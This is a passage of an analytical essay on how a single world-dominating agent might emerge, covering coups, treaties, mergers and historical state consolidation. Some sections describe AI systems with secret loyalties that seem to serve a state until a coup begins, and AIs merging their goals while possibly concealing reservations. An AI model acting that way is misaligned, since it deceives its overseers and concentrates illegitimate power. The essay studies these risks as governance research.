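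Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A government takeover would change who led without necessarily reducing the lead, and might extend it if the government combined the staff and chips of several companies. It would also put a great deal of power in one place. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses how a national project might work, and recommends controls like those on nuclear weapons so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked.

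### Seizing a state from within

A small group might take control of the leading state from within. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought consider how heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could do this. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace many of them, and might control armies of robots and drones. This loyalty could also be secret, with the systems appearing to serve the state until the coup began.

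A successful coup would put one group in charge of one country, but it wouldn't make that group a singleton, because other countries would still have their own governments, weapons and AI. An American dictator, for example, would still face Russian and Chinese submarines.

A coup could still make a singleton more likely. The new rulers wouldn't be constrained by elections or public opinion, which helped to restrain the United States in the 1940s, and they might try as hard as Davidson imagines to keep their technology from spreading. But they might also drive away researchers and allies, and frighten other states into sabotage.

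The greater danger is probably a takeover that crosses borders. If many governments and armies depended on AI from one company, hidden loyalties in its systems could give one group control of several states at once, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping access to the most advanced AI open to many parties. These measures would make control of any one country less valuable, but would not help much against hidden loyalties if all those parties used the same few models.

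## Unification by agreement, merger or shared values

Agents can also unite without any of them winning, and P(A) in the formula above is the chance that they do. A treaty, a merger or the spread of shared values creates a singleton only if the resulting union can overrule its members. An agreement about a single technology can cover the whole world without creating a union with nearly that much power.

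### The Baruch Plan

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech by Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, set out the terms on which the United States would give up its nuclear monopoly. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and only it could lawfully do research on atomic explosives. Cheating would be easier to spot because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working.

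The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), states would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. In December the Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The proposals never took effect because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

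Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems that could each have made it fail. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, after which the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept its bombs and the information. Henry Wallace, then the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that the plan asked it to show both immediately. Another problem affects arms control in general. Inspections thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb programme would have exposed the Soviet Union to other military risks.

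Neither side was very committed anyway. By the middle of 1946 the American government had lost any hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered little. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The Authority would have needed its members' armies to punish a great power, so it would not have been a singleton. An earlier American report, on which Baruch based his plan, even proposed spreading the Authority's plants among countries so that none would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement collapsed. Baruch hoped for more, since he said countries would want a guarantee against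 war itself before they gave up a winning weapon. A body that could give such a guarantee would have come much closer to being a singleton.

This is only one case, and it came just after a catastrophic war. It suggests that a frightening new technology can lead governments to make proposals that would normally look absurd, but that those proposals may not be sincere.

### Treaties on advanced AI

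*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and would at first be the only members of its governing council. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, which is less than DeepSeek's R1 model needed in 2025. It would also restrict research on better algorithms and ban keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored facilities.

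The treaty would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

This narrow agreement would regulate what every country could do with AI chips, but the two governments leading it would keep their own armies and check on each other independently. It might even make a singleton less likely while it lasted, because it would stop anyone from gaining a large lead.

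The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, goes further. It recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They also confine AI-driven growth to monitored zones, so that neither economy can grow much faster than the other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, America's would become about nine times larger relative to China's within ten years.

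Around 2040, once the governments are confident that their AI systems are safe, they hand these systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Politicians still make policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

This world is multipolar until the handover. Alexander expects that countries or companies will give their AI systems different values, and that the systems will bargain over any conflicts. After the handover, the world is still multipolar if each country's missiles are under its own AI, but the systems form a singleton if they bind themselves to a joint settlement that no country can leave.

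Plan A needs an ending like this because its inspections can't work forever. A country could hide the other 1.5% of chips, and the project estimates that these might give it a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous AI. If a university's computers were enough, counting chips would no longer reveal who was training one. A narrow agreement may therefore fail unless it becomes much closer to a singleton.

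The prospects for a deal also depend on who gains from it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers draw from the Baruch Plan is that rivals won't think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Plan A would instead remove the leader's advantage by enforcing a tie. That would suit China, which is behind, so the difficulty is persuading the United States to give up its lead. The leader has the most reason to agree while its lead is too small to rely on, or while it fears losing control of its own AI. A treaty therefore seems more likely before an intelligence explosion than during one.

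The project doesn't expect governments to adopt its plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that individual authors put the chance of adoption at 3–15%, and that their analysis gives the deal a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the chance of avoiding such a failure gives about 2–8%. This is not an estimate of P(A), because other treaties are possible, but it is low given that the figures come from the plan's own supporters. Kokotajlo was more encouraged in an August interview with Lawfare. About 1,000 AI company employees had since signed a petition calling for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

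### Copies that would die for one another

Governments find it hard to trust each other partly because they can't see each other's intentions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that minds that can copy themselves could get around this problem. He discusses emulations, which are software models of human brains accurate enough to do the same work. He thinks they would form superorganisms, groups whose members sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, as ants do for their colony.

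He first argues that an employer might multiply output several times over by saving an emulation at its most alert, running a fresh copy for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. The employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Both methods work much better if the copies don't mind being deleted.

Some people might not mind being deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Employers could choose such people to emulate, then strengthen the attitude through training.

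Copies also make loyalty easier to check. All copies of a saved mind start with the same values, so an employer could test some of them exhaustively, stage temptations for them, and inspect their software. The results would apply to every new copy. A superorganism could staff a whole army or police force with copies of a tested mind, replacing each one with a fresh copy before experience could change its values.

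Competition would then favour these groups. Because emulations are cheap to copy, their numbers would grow until wages barely covered the cost of the computers they ran on. At that point, even a slightly more productive group could outbid the others for computers. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

Superorganisms could also accept losses that no human society would. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies that it could replace, and if its hardware doubled every month, it would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months.

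None of this yet produces a singleton, since there could be many superorganisms. Shulman's last step is a new kind of treaty under which each superorganism would contribute copies to joint inspection teams that search every member's territory. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, erasing what they had seen, so they could report a violation without carrying military secrets home. Shulman thinks such a system could become a global singleton if it had enough members.

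### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he doubits that this would extend very far. In both biology and human organizations, values are closely aligned within small units and much less so within large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a species do, and a team shares more than a nation. He infers that keeping values aligned takes a lot of resources at large scales.

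He thinks Shulman treats values as if they were a small file that a large mind could easily store in every part. But values may be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned. If different parts of an organization adapt to different conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

Constantly returning to one saved mind would avoid the drift but reduce innovation. If one emulation spends years on engineering and another on law, they may learn things that nobody can combine in a single mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility.

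He thinks most of the gains don't require shared values, because property rights, contracts and trade already get strangers to cooperate. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other groups, and applying the same rules among copies would take little extra effort. Even if more value sharing were worthwhile, he concludes, organizations would become somewhat larger, but nothing would make them grow to include the whole world.

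Hanson is right about that last point, because Shulman's economic argument favours larger groups but contains no reason for the number of groups to fall to one. The innovation problem also seems serious, though it applies more to businesses than to inspectors or soldiers, who can do much of their work without years of new learning. Copies with the same values also don't necessarily have the same aims. Copies of a selfish person would each put themselves first, and copies of an AI that serves its user would work against each other if their users were in conflict.

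Contracts are a weaker answer where no court can enforce them, as in war and arms control. Shulman relies most on shared values in those areas. His joint inspectors could search a country without retaining its secrets, which bears directly on the problem that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Hanson's post doesn't discuss these inspectors. A government would still have to trust the computers that the inspectors ran on, and let them look everywhere. But this part of Shulman's argument holds up best, and it doesn't require superorganisms to dominate the economy, because any states that had reliable, copyable inspectors could use them.

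The war example is only partly right. A superorganism could bear huge losses only if enough factories and saved copies escaped the retaliation. Its advantage would disappear against another superorganism, because both would be equally willing to strike first. That might lead to a treaty or to a very destructive war.

### What would make one organization the efficient size?

Economists since Ronald Coase have explained the size of companies by comparing the cost of buying something from outsiders with the cost of organizing it internally. The cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out in *trade or merge?* (2008) that two companies that want to cooperate face the same choice. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and workers to serve the company's interests.

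In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argues that AI could remove most of this trouble. Many industries would be more efficient if their companies were larger, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so companies stop growing. If every worker were an AI with the chief executive's goals, there would be no office politics and little need for monitoring, and companies could grow much larger. Considering efficiency alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thinks some countries might put all their productive resources under one AI and outcompete those that refused.

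A simple model shows how far costs would have to fall. Suppose the net gain per worker from belonging to an organization is

a ln n − cn

where

- n is the number of workers, or their equivalent in AI labour;
- a is the strength of the gains from size, including savings on dealings with outsiders;
- c is the internal coordination cost that each extra worker adds per head.

The gain is greatest when n = a/c, so a/c is the efficient size of an organization. If that size is now a million workers, and the world has about 3.6 billion, a/c must rise 3,600-fold before a single organization employing everyone is efficient. Suppose AI cuts the cost of internal coordination, and so c, to a thousandth of its current level. If AI also makes contracts and trade cheaper, so that a falls to a tenth, the efficient size rises only 100-fold, to 100 million workers, leaving room for 36 such organizations. If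 a and c fall by the same proportion, the efficient size doesn't change.

Dai's argument is mainly about c, while Hanson's point about contracts is about a. Shared goals leave some internal costs in place, because a central planner still has to find out what is happening in millions of places and respond in time. The gains from size may also run out well before an organization covers the world. In that case, free internal coordination would make a single organization possible but wouldn't give anyone a reason to create it.

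For the efficient size to reach one, then, running things internally would have to become cheaper much faster than trading does, and the gains from size would have to continue all the way up. Even then, governments might not allow it. If each large country put its economy under one AI, the result would be a handful of giant organizations with armies, and the last merger would need a treaty or a war. (The economists Alesina and Spolaore have applied a similar trade-off to the size of states.)

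### Agents that combine their goals

AI systems with different goals might still become one agent. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that they could combine their utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of how much they value each outcome. Two systems might build a successor that maximizes

U = wU1 + (1 − w)U2

where U1 and U2 are their original utility functions and w is the weight they agree to give the first.

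Suppose two AI systems are about to fight over 100 units of resources. The first has a 60% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 30 units. The first can expect 42 units from fighting and the second 28. If each values resources in proportion to their amount, both would do better by merging into a successor that devoted, say, 60 units to the first system's goals and 40 to the second's. Unlike a treaty, the successor would have no separate members who might later withdraw. If every powerful agent joined the merger, the successor would clearly be a singleton.

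The two systems would have to agree on their chances in a war, and each would have an incentive to exaggerate its own. They would also need to check that the successor had the agreed goals and that neither system had kept anything back. They might build the successor where both could watch, and transfer their resources to it gradually. But this method assumes that an AI can write down its goals and prove to others that it has them, whereas developers can't reliably read the goals of present systems from their software. An AI that obeys a government also couldn't merge without that government's consent, so the merger would face all the difficulties of a treaty.

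Getting every powerful agent to join is harder than getting two to join. If most of them merged, those outside might enjoy the peace without giving anything up, or wait for better terms. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would reverse this incentive to stay out once it had enough followers. But the first few followers would gain little from it, and they would need reliable ways to tell real followers from pretenders.

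## The historical rate at which states have merged, and what governs it

Political units have been combining for thousands of years, and Bostrom's case for an eventual singleton relies partly on that trend. Several scholars have measured the trend and projected when it would produce a single world state, with dates ranging from 2200 to 5000.

### Fewer and larger polities

The simplest measure is a count of polities, which are politically independent units of any size from a village to an empire. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, that the number peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC and had since fallen to 193. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) cites his earlier estimates, from 1978, of under 200,000 polities around 9000 BC and a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. Most of these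 polities were villages that left no written records, so all the early figures are guesses.

If these estimates are even roughly right, the number of polities tripled before it began to fall. Farming allowed populations to grow, and villages that grew too large split in two. For thousands of years this created new polities faster than conquerors could absorb them. So at least one technological transition seems to have left the world more divided for a very long time.

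A plain count treats Monaco and Russia as equals. Taagepera, a political scientist, instead uses an "effective number" of polities, which gives large ones more weight:

N = A²/ΣAi²

where

- A is the world's land area without Antarctica, 133 million km²;
- Ai is the area of each polity, and Σ means that the squares of all these areas are added up.

Three equal states give an effective number of 3. Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land also give 3, because the smallest hardly affects the result. Small states' slight effect makes the measure practical for ancient history, since historians know least about small polities. Taagepera took the areas of the large polities from historical atlases.

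By this measure, the number fell from about a million before 3000 BC to 24 in 1995. The earlier figure assumes that a typical group of ten people controlled about 100 km². The fall was uneven, and *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera 1978) identifies three jumps in the size of the largest states. The first, around 2800 BC, came with the rise of cities. The second came around 600 BC, when the Medes and Persians learned to delegate power to governors without losing control of them, and set up relay stations for messengers. The third began around 1600 with Europe's lead in technology, and the telegraph later helped sustain it.

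Communication speed seems to have mattered a great deal. Before the second jump, no empire grew much beyond 1.3 million km², the area of a circle with a radius of about 650 km. A mounted messenger covering 100 km a day would have taken about a week to ride from the center to the edge. Persia reached about four times that area. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) also links the phases of growth to the speed of messages.

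### When would the trend produce a world state?

Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to 5,000 years of data:

N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. On this curve the effective number halves about every 365 years. A single world state means N = 1, which happens when

t = ln(1300)/0.0019 = 7.17/0.0019 ≈ 3774

Taagepera rounds this to 3800 and treats it as the date by which a world state has a 50% chance of existing. The actual numbers have differed from the curve by up to a factor of ten. If they fall as far below it in future as they ever have, a world state could appear briefly around 2600. He considers an earlier one highly unlikely.

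Reducing the rate from 0.0019 to 0.0018 moves the date from 3774 to 3983. The choice of period matters more. Taagepera's areas for Han China, Rome and Parthia imply that two thousand years ago the effective number was about 300. At its average rate of decline from then to 1995, it would not reach 1 until about 4500.

He repeated the exercise with population instead of land. The curve fits less well and reaches 1 around 4300. Even that date looks too early, because the effective number by population was already about 5 around AD 100, when Han China and Rome ruled a large share of humanity. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. Population is probably a better guide to power than land, much of which is desert or tundra, and by population the world has not become more unified in 1,900 years.

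Other projections use different data. Taagepera reports that Raoul Naroll, in 1967, gave a world state a 50% chance by 2200, and that Louis Marano, in 1973, extrapolated the growth of the largest empire and found that it would cover all the land in 3500. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) uses all 289 cases in a worldwide catalogue of archaeological traditions and finds that political integration followed a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) updates the work on effective numbers and stresses that "projections are not predictions".

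| Projection | What it extends | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | 2200 (50% chance) |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of polities | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire, exponential | 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by land, exponential | 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population, exponential | 4300 |
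| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by land, exponential | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Area of the largest state, exponential | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number by population, exponential | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Land and population measures combined | 4600 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration, quadratic | By 5000 |

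The two early dates are the least convincing. Naroll assumed that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Carneiro's date of 2300 requires the decline to speed up a great deal. If the number of polities kept falling at the average percentage rate that took it from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in 2005, it would reach one around 3970. By 2005 Carneiro expected a world state to take hundreds of years, and perhaps thousands.

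The later dates agree better, but most of them come from the same researcher and overlapping data. They also all depend on the cause of the trend continuing. If states grew because messages travelled faster, that cause is nearly exhausted, because messages already cross the world in under a second, and there are still nearly 200 states.

### The trend since 1800

The number of independent countries has more than doubled since the late 1940s, from about 74 to nearly 200. Much of the increase came from the end of the colonial empires, and a smaller part from the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. The effective number by land reached its low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was near its peak, and was 19 in 1990, just before the Soviet Union broke up. *Global State Formation*, a paper from the Institute for Research on World-Systems, argues that decolonization has partly masked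 a continuing trend towards larger polities, seen in the growing size of the leading powers and in new international organizations.

Taagepera similarly thinks that the world is unlikely to become as divided as it was in 1500. That would require the United States, Australia, Brazil, and the main parts of Russia, China and Canada all to break into several pieces. But the pause in unification has lasted longer than decolonization. The areas he gives for the four largest states in 1800 imply an effective number of states of no more than about 23, almost the same as 24 in 1995.

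World output rose roughly fiftyfold between those dates. Industrialization helped to build huge empires, but the land ended up about as divided as before. The last transition therefore gives little reason to expect an intelligence explosion to speed up political mergers along with technology. If mergers did speed up a hundredfold, the 1,750 years left on Taagepera's curve would take less than 18. At the historical rate, the effective number would fall by only 2% during a ten-year takeoff.

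Large empires also tend not to last. Taagepera measured how long 78 major polities stayed above half their maximum size, and found a median of 130 years. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more, and he found no sign that durations had changed over 5,000 years. Polities that expanded slowly lasted somewhat longer, but the correlation is weak. The long trend could still continue, because large states often replaced those that fell. But a projected date for a world state doesn't imply that the state would last.

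Taagepera's explanation for the end of the colonial empires is relevant to technological leads in general. Conquest is easy when an army advances faster than its technology spreads, because its victims have no time to copy the technology. European empires grew this way, but they depended more on other peoples' relative weakness than on superior organization. Once the conquered peoples acquired the technology, the empires began to break up.

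### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. He repeated the argument in a 2015 talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years. He defines a world state as collective control over organized violence. Countries could keep their own taxes, schools and even armies, but they could use force only with authorization from something like a stronger United Nations with the power to enforce its decisions. Such a state would control less than Bostrom's singleton, which also controls taxation and territory, but it would come close to a singleton if it could stop any member from using its army.

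Part of Wendt's argument is that war has become more destructive. It does more damage to both sides as their economies become more dependent on one another. Military competition also produces ever more destructive weapons, because every state copies whatever won the last war. Wendt thinks nuclear weapons have made war between major powers suicidal.

The other part comes from the philosopher Hegel. People want others to recognize them and their group as equals, and will fight for this even when it makes them less secure. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) explains why Wendt thinks unequal recognition can't last. Those who lack it keep struggling, and suppressing them is expensive. Even the dominant side gains little, because it places less value on respect from people it regards as inferior. States can recognize one another by choice, as they do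 now, but any of them can withdraw that recognition, and only a world state could enforce it as a right.

Wendt thinks that even a world of democracies at peace with each other would be unstable. Each would still claim the right to decide alone when to kill foreigners, without having to answer to them, and he considers this incompatible with the democracies' own principles. He also finds it implausible that the long fall in the number of polities would stop at two states that balanced each other for ever.

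The material part of his argument can also be used against his conclusion. States have merged mainly by conquest, and major powers can no longer unite that way if war between them has become suicidal. Carneiro, who also expects a world state, says that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If both are right, nuclear powers may have no way left to unite.

Wendt also counts the increase in states since the Second World War as evidence for his view, presumably because colonized peoples had to win recognition before they could join a union as equals. This is a reasonable account of decolonization, but his theory is very hard to test if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support it. His example of the European Union has also weakened, because he expected it to consolidate further and Britain left in 2020. As he acknowledged, its members have been slowest to give up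 control of their armed forces.

In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether a world state is inevitable. Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the school that explains international politics by the ideas people hold. Shannon objected that Wendt neglects human choice while also relying on it, and thought that talk of inevitability distracted from the conditions under which people might choose a world state. Shannon seems right, because a struggle for recognition happens only if people decide to struggle, and they could decide to stop at independence.

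Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. James Burnham argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that monopolized them. Neither has happened in nearly 80 years. Jebari and Adler expect a "world system of governance" within a few centuries, but their definition includes a union of sovereign states bound by trade and institutions, which need not be a singleton. They reject John Mearsheimer's objection that oceans make it too hard for any power to dominate the world, arguing that satellites, long-range drones and nuclear-powered fleets have made oceans less of an obstacle. This is a good reply about distance, but it doesn't address the nuclear weapons held by states across the ocean.

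### Shared costs against different preferences

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) offers an economic explanation of borders. A large country spreads the cost of its government over more taxpayers. But its people also differ more in what they want from that government, so more of them live with policies they dislike.

In their model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and people close together have similar preferences. Each nation occupies a stretch of the line and has one government in the middle. With N equal nations, each is 1/N long, so the average person is 1/(4N) from the government. The average cost per person is then

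ga/(4N) + kN

where

- g is the benefit of a government whose policies suit a person perfectly;
- a is the share of that benefit lost per unit of distance from the government;
- k is the fixed cost of running one government, for courts, defence and so on.

More nations reduce the first cost and increase the second. The total is lowest when

N = √(ga/(4k))

If people can vote on borders, the model gives a larger number:

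N = √(ga/(2k))

This is about 41% more nations than the number that minimizes the average cost. People near a border prefer smaller countries because they pay the same taxes as everyone else in their country but live under policies that suit them least. In the model, borders are stable only when they suit these people.

The number of nations falls towards one if preferences become more alike, if people care less about the differences, or if government becomes more expensive to duplicate. But because the number varies with the square root of ga/k, halving it requires ga/k to fall to a quarter. Going from 193 nations to one would require ga/k to fall by a factor of 193², or about 37,000. Starting from Taagepera's effective number of 24, the factor would be 576. The model is far too simple for these figures to be forecasts, since real nations differ in size and people disagree about many things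 at once. Still, it suggests that moderate increases in the benefits of unity would produce larger countries but not a single one.

A world state could be easier to form if it had fewer powers. People disagree much more about religion, language and schools than about whether somebody should prevent nuclear war. A world government like Wendt's, which controlled only organized violence, would have a smaller *a* than one that governed everything, though its members would still disagree about when to use force.

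Free trade, by contrast, weakens the incentive for states to merge. When countries block imports, a company in a small country has few customers, so people gain from belonging to a large country. With free trade, that company can sell to the whole world without its country merging with another. Alesina and Spolaore, later writing with Romain Wacziarg, used this to explain why the number of countries rose as trade expanded after 1945. Jebari and Adler instead take the growth of world trade, from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, as a sign that global governance is approaching. Trade probably does increase the demand for common rules, but it also removes one of the main reasons for having a common government.

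The model also covers dictators, who need the support of only some of their subjects. If δ is the share they have to satisfy, the number of nations that gives rulers as a group the most revenue is

N = √(δga/(2k))

If rulers needed the support of only 1% of their people, there would be a tenth as many nations as under voting, or about 19 instead of 193. This fits the history of large empires, whose rulers rarely sought the consent of border provinces. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, the required share of support, δ, could approach zero. But the formula gives the number of states that suits rulers collectively, and the existing rulers would still have to settle which of them stayed in power.

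### Geography

Carneiro's explanation of how the first states formed depends on whether the losers of a war can escape. He compared the villages of Amazonia with those on the coast of Peru. Both fought wars, and the Kuikuru, whom he studied in Brazil, got more food per unit of land and labour than the Inca did. But the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca built an empire of about ten million.

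The Amazonian forest was so large that a defeated village could move and farm elsewhere. In Peru, farmland lay in narrow river valleys between desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, defeated villages had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms fought until some valleys had a single ruler. Carneiro calls this confinement circumscription, and also finds it in the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus. Where people were confined only by other people, as among the Maya, states formed more slowly.

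China spent much of its history as one state, while Europe never did after Rome. Jared Diamond suggested that this was because mountains, peninsulas and seas divided Europe into natural units. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng tested this idea by simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbours sometimes fought, and the side with more productive land was more likely to win and take territory. Mountains, seas and harsh climates made conquest harder, and conquered areas could break away again.

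Chance affects which wars break out and who wins in the simulation, but over repeated runs China tended to unify, while Europe tended to remain divided among several states. Varying the geography showed that rugged terrain was enough to produce this difference but wasn't necessary. The location of good farmland also produced it, because northern China has a large and very productive core from which one state could outgrow its neighbours. The model matches history less well in Africa and the Americas.

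In Carneiro's theory, barriers around a region, such as a desert, help unification because they keep the losers of a war from leaving. The barriers that prevent unification in the simulations are inside the region, such as a mountain range across the middle, and they protect the losers where they are. Unification should therefore be easiest in a region like northern China, which has barriers around it but few within.

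The whole Earth increasingly looks like such a region. No habitable land is left for a defeated people to settle, and aircraft and ships can cross every natural barrier. Geography therefore favours a single state more than it ever has. The main remaining barriers are artificial, such as nuclear arsenals, which protect a country much better than mountains did.

### Outside enemies

The main rival explanation for China's unity is the threat from the steppe, the grassland to its north. Mounted nomads could raid farming communities anywhere along a very long frontier, and only a large state had the resources to defend all of it. A larger farming state was also a stronger opponent and a richer target, so the nomads formed larger alliances too. Western Europe was further from the steppe and faced less of this pressure.

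Peter Turchin, who reviewed Hoffman's book on European conquest, surveyed more than 60 states that had reached at least a million km² before 1800. Over 90% had arisen in or beside the belt of desert and steppe that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. This is striking evidence that the frontier mattered, though some of it may reflect the ease of moving armies across open country. The frontier explanation is also compatible with the simulations, since nomads could give the Chinese a reason to unite while a productive northern plain gave one state the means to do it.

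Research on earlier societies also connects unification with conflict. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (2009) argues that warfare between groups favours larger and more complex groups, and tests this on a database of the world's largest territorial states. *Political Integration without Warfare* disputes Carneiro's assumption that independent communities were constantly at war, but it agrees that communities sometimes unite because a neighbouring government threatens to subjugate them, so the threat can lead to a merger even if no fighting takes place.

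### Why the last merger may be different

On Taagepera's curve, the fall from two states to one takes 365 years, the same as every earlier halving. But the last merger would lack much of what drove the earlier ones. When two villages united against a third, each gained an ally. The last two blocs would have no enemy except each other.

Fear of each other could still lead the two blocs to merge. Countries spent about $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and a world state could save most of that. But each bloc would first have to hand its weapons to a government that its main enemy might come to control. A treaty to limit weapons might save much of the money without that risk, and each side could leave if the other cheated.

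A complete merger would also weaken one of the forces that hold large states together, the need for a common defence. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, defence is part of the fixed cost that people save by sharing a government. A province that leaves a country today may have to defend itself against that country's enemies, but one that left a world state would face a threat only from that state. The world state might therefore have to rely more on force to keep its members.

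The largest empires owed much of their size to thinly populated land, such as the Mongol steppe, northern Canada and the Australian desert. Taagepera points out that states have now claimed all such land outside Antarctica. To set a new record for size, a state would have to take land from other states or persuade them to join.

A shared danger such as a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI might take the place of an outside enemy. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would reduce many such dangers, which gives people a reason to want one. But countries that stayed out of a union against pandemics would still be safer because of it, whereas those that stay out of an alliance against invaders may be left undefended.

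## Which of these arguments carry over to any technological species

All the evidence so far about leads, conquests and mergers comes from one species on one planet. Some of it would apply to any species that builds machines, but the rest depends on Earth's geography and history, or on how people evolved to think.

### Growth

The growth arithmetic is the safest part to generalize. Head starts and doubling times can differ between species, but the formula that turns them into a ratio is the same for all of them.

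If long-lived aliens did everything ten times more slowly than humans, their leads and their doubling times would both be ten times as long, so the ratio between leader and follower would be the same as ours. But once machines do the research, the doubling time depends on the machines' speed, not their makers'. If human projects are five months apart and AI then doubles in capability every month, the leader gets 32 times ahead before its rival starts. The slow aliens' projects would be 50 months apart, and 50 doublings is a factor of about 10^15. Growth would hit some limit long before that, but the leader would have years at that limit before its rival began. The rivals would also be slow to notice the danger and respond. A slow-living species may therefore be more likely than ours to end up with one dominant agent, unless rivals can get hold of the leader's machines, which would work just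 as fast for them.

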